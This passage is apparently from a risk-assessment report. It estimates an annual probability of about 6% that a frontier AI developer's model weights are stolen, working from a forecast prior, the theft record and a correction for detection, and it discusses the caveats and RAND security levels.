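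For the weights, the forecast prior counts as one event in 24 developer-years. The two years since the forecast add 8.5 developer-years after the discount, with no theft. One event in 32.5 developer-years gives 0.031 public thefts a year. Dividing by 0.5, the share of thefts that become public, gives 0.062, or a 6% chance. The low end of the range uses the borrowed rate of one in 1,000, also corrected for detection. The high end is the 0.47 bound, which comes from the record without any outside evidence.

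The ends of these ranges come from different assumptions rather than a single model, so they are not 95% intervals. The 6% may be too high for a closed developer, since the Metaculus question covers leaks of any system as well as theft of the best one. A developer could justify a lower figure by showing that it had reached RAND's security level 4, which is higher than Daily Sabah reported for OpenAI and Anthropic. The form should state the security level, if known, alongside the probability.
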